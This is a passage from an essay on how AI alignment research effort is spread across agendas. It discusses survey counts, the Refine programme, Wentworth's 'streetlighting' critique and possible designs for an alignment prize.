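Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* shows work spread much more widely. It sorts about 770 papers and posts, nearly all from the year to November 2025, into 74 research agendas, each of which may involve several organisations. The four largest agendas contain only 22% of the entries. By the same index, the entries are as spread out as if they were divided equally among about 42 agendas.

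Much of the difference comes from the categories. Arb Research divides interpretability into more than a dozen agendas, while Silva counts it as one subfield. Arb Research also set out to map the whole field, so it would have looked for small agendas. Silva's count covers only the main tracks of conferences, so it misses work published elsewhere. It includes two papers on control over six years, while Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on control in a single year.

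Both surveys have other weaknesses. Silva uses a narrow definition of safety and classifies papers by title and abstract. The Arb Research reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda and say they mostly captured problems that people can already write papers about. One commenter pointed out that the titles listed under their own organisation's agenda were not real publications.

Effort looks more concentrated by staff numbers than by Arb Research's publication counts. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour through training. For weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem that Wen and colleagues gave their AI agents, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates between 2 and 20. The figure of 600 for the whole field must leave out most of the companies' training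 staff, since it counts only 15 people at OpenAI. Attention also varies by problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that could help with specifying human values but only six that could help with making an AI accept correction or shutdown.

None of these counts shows that too many people work on the larger topics. A topic may be popular because it is the most promising, and in Block's model the best allocation can assign several contestants to one approach.

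### Refine

In 2022 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi tried to increase the variety of approaches to alignment. Shimi argued that no existing approach looked sufficient, and that difficult discoveries have often depended on evidence from people who saw the problem in different ways. But newcomers mostly learned from established researchers and picked up their mentors' assumptions along with their advice, which made it harder to think of anything very different.

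Shimi's alternative was Refine, a programme at the alignment company Conjecture. Its five participants spent two weeks studying the history of science and different views of alignment, then ten weeks developing their own ideas. Shimi gave them feedback as a generalist, so they would not have to adopt a specialist's agenda.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), which Shimi wrote a few weeks after the programme ended, reports that none of the five participants met the goal of becoming researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had moved towards helping the field grow, and one wanted to study more first. They had published about 25 posts between them, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

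Shimi blamed recruitment first. Conjecture had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so it was unlikely to attract linguists or sociologists. Shimi also thought the selection process should have put more weight on traits such as the ability to generate ideas, and that participants should have learned earlier what was wrong with existing approaches.

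The programme had five participants and no comparison group, so its results can't show whether this kind of programme works, and a few weeks is very little time to judge a new research agenda. The results do suggest that freedom to choose an approach produces limited variety when the people choosing have similar backgrounds. Shimi ended the programme after one cohort, partly because of doubts about its goal. It trained people to find new directions but left them to work out what would solve alignment, and Shimi preferred to work on that question directly.

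### Tractable problems and central ones

A field can explore many approaches and still neglect the most important problems. In December 2024 John Wentworth, a judge of the Alignment Awards, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this had happened to alignment. Wentworth called it "streetlighting", after the joke behind the streetlight effect. The essay assumes that most researchers were doing it and tries to explain why.

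Selection is part of the explanation. One newcomer spends months on ELK, correctly concludes that they are making no progress and leaves. Another works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their claims, and produces modest results. The second newcomer gets more funding and stays, whether or not those results matter.

Suppose 100 researchers split evenly between an easy topic and a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the easy topic get a publishable result, compared with 10% on the hard one, and funders renew only the grants of researchers who get one. After one year, 40 researchers remain on the easy topic and five on the hard one. The easy topic's share of the field has risen from 50% to 89%, although nobody has changed their mind about which topic matters more.

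Wentworth also thinks that many people turn away from a hard problem when they can't see how to start, then find reasons to work on something easier. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. This separation resembles Zollman's sparse networks, but Wentworth wants it to protect work on the central problems, not to increase variety for its own sake.

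One reader replied in a later LessWrong review that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. In the example, a year on the hard topic is worth more on average only if a result there is worth over eight times as much as one on the easy topic. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a large training programme, and objected to attributing a disagreement to other researchers' mental failings.

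Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that people could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Other researchers defended mainstream work because it tests ideas on real models, which can expose mistakes that a theorist would miss. Some theorists agreed that this work was valuable but argued that an additional person would contribute more by working on neglected theory.

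The selection argument is the most convincing part of Wentworth's case because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what researchers are thinking. But selection would produce the same concentration whether or not the hard topic was worth pursuing, so the argument can't show that the field has chosen badly. A prize that rewards only finished results would select people in the same way.

### What an alignment prize could do

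Separate prizes for each approach would address crowding most directly, but Block's version needs a list of approaches and an estimate of each one's chance of success. An organiser running a second ELK contest could start with the sixteen groups from the first. Estimating their chances would be much harder. If one attempt costs £50,000, the prize must be at least £200,000 for an approach with a 25% chance of success and £500,000 for one with a 10% chance. Experts could easily disagree about which of those estimates is right for a given approach.

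A cruder rule would limit the number of awards per group and reserve some money for proposals that fit no group. This would need no estimates, but the organiser would have to settle disputes about which group an entry belongs to, and contestants would have a reason to describe familiar ideas as new. The limit should apply only to prizes for new approaches, so that it doesn't penalise useful replications.

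Delayed disclosure keeps entries private at first and then publishes them, as in TopCoder's mixed group. It prevents early copying but can't undo the effect of papers that everyone has already read. To benefit from publication, contestants need enough time afterward to combine ideas. They must also agree not to post their work elsewhere first, which may be unpopular in a field where people use public posts to get feedback and find jobs.

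Delay causes a particular problem when the organiser judges entries by looking for counterexamples. Publishing a counterexample usually reveals the idea it defeats, so the organiser would have to hold it back. The organiser could send it privately to everyone who has already submitted a version of that idea, then publish it when the private stage ends.

Paying for documented failures would address a different problem, the weak incentive to report negative results, which Navaie lists among the faults of mainstream AI research that alignment needs to avoid. Suppose three teams have tried an approach with P = λ = 1/2 and failed. A fourth team that doesn't know about these failures may still think it has a 25% chance of success. If the three teams report them, the fourth can work out that the approach has only a one-in-nine chance of being viable, and that its own chance of success is under 6%.

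The organiser could approve plans before work begins and limit the number of payments, to avoid paying for attempts that were bound to fail. Reports would need enough detail for a reader to judge whether the approach was poor or had only been carried out poorly, and the organiser should publish them as evidence without concluding that the approach cannot work. This scheme would resemble a programme of small grants, so it would suit an organiser who already has people to review applications.

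Varying the starting material is probably the easiest remedy to try, because the organiser doesn't have to estimate which approaches will work. The organiser could randomly assign contestants different amounts of earlier work to read, from the problem alone to the full list of ideas and counterexamples. This would also provide the comparison group that the ELK contest lacked.

This works only if contestants don't already know the material, so it suits newcomers better than established researchers. Refine's experience suggests advertising well outside the usual forums to find newcomers. The groups also need to work separately for long enough to develop their ideas, or the extra variety may soon disappear, as it did among Chen and colleagues' AI agents. The main drawback is that contestants who receive less material will repeat more known mistakes, and someone will have to read their entries.
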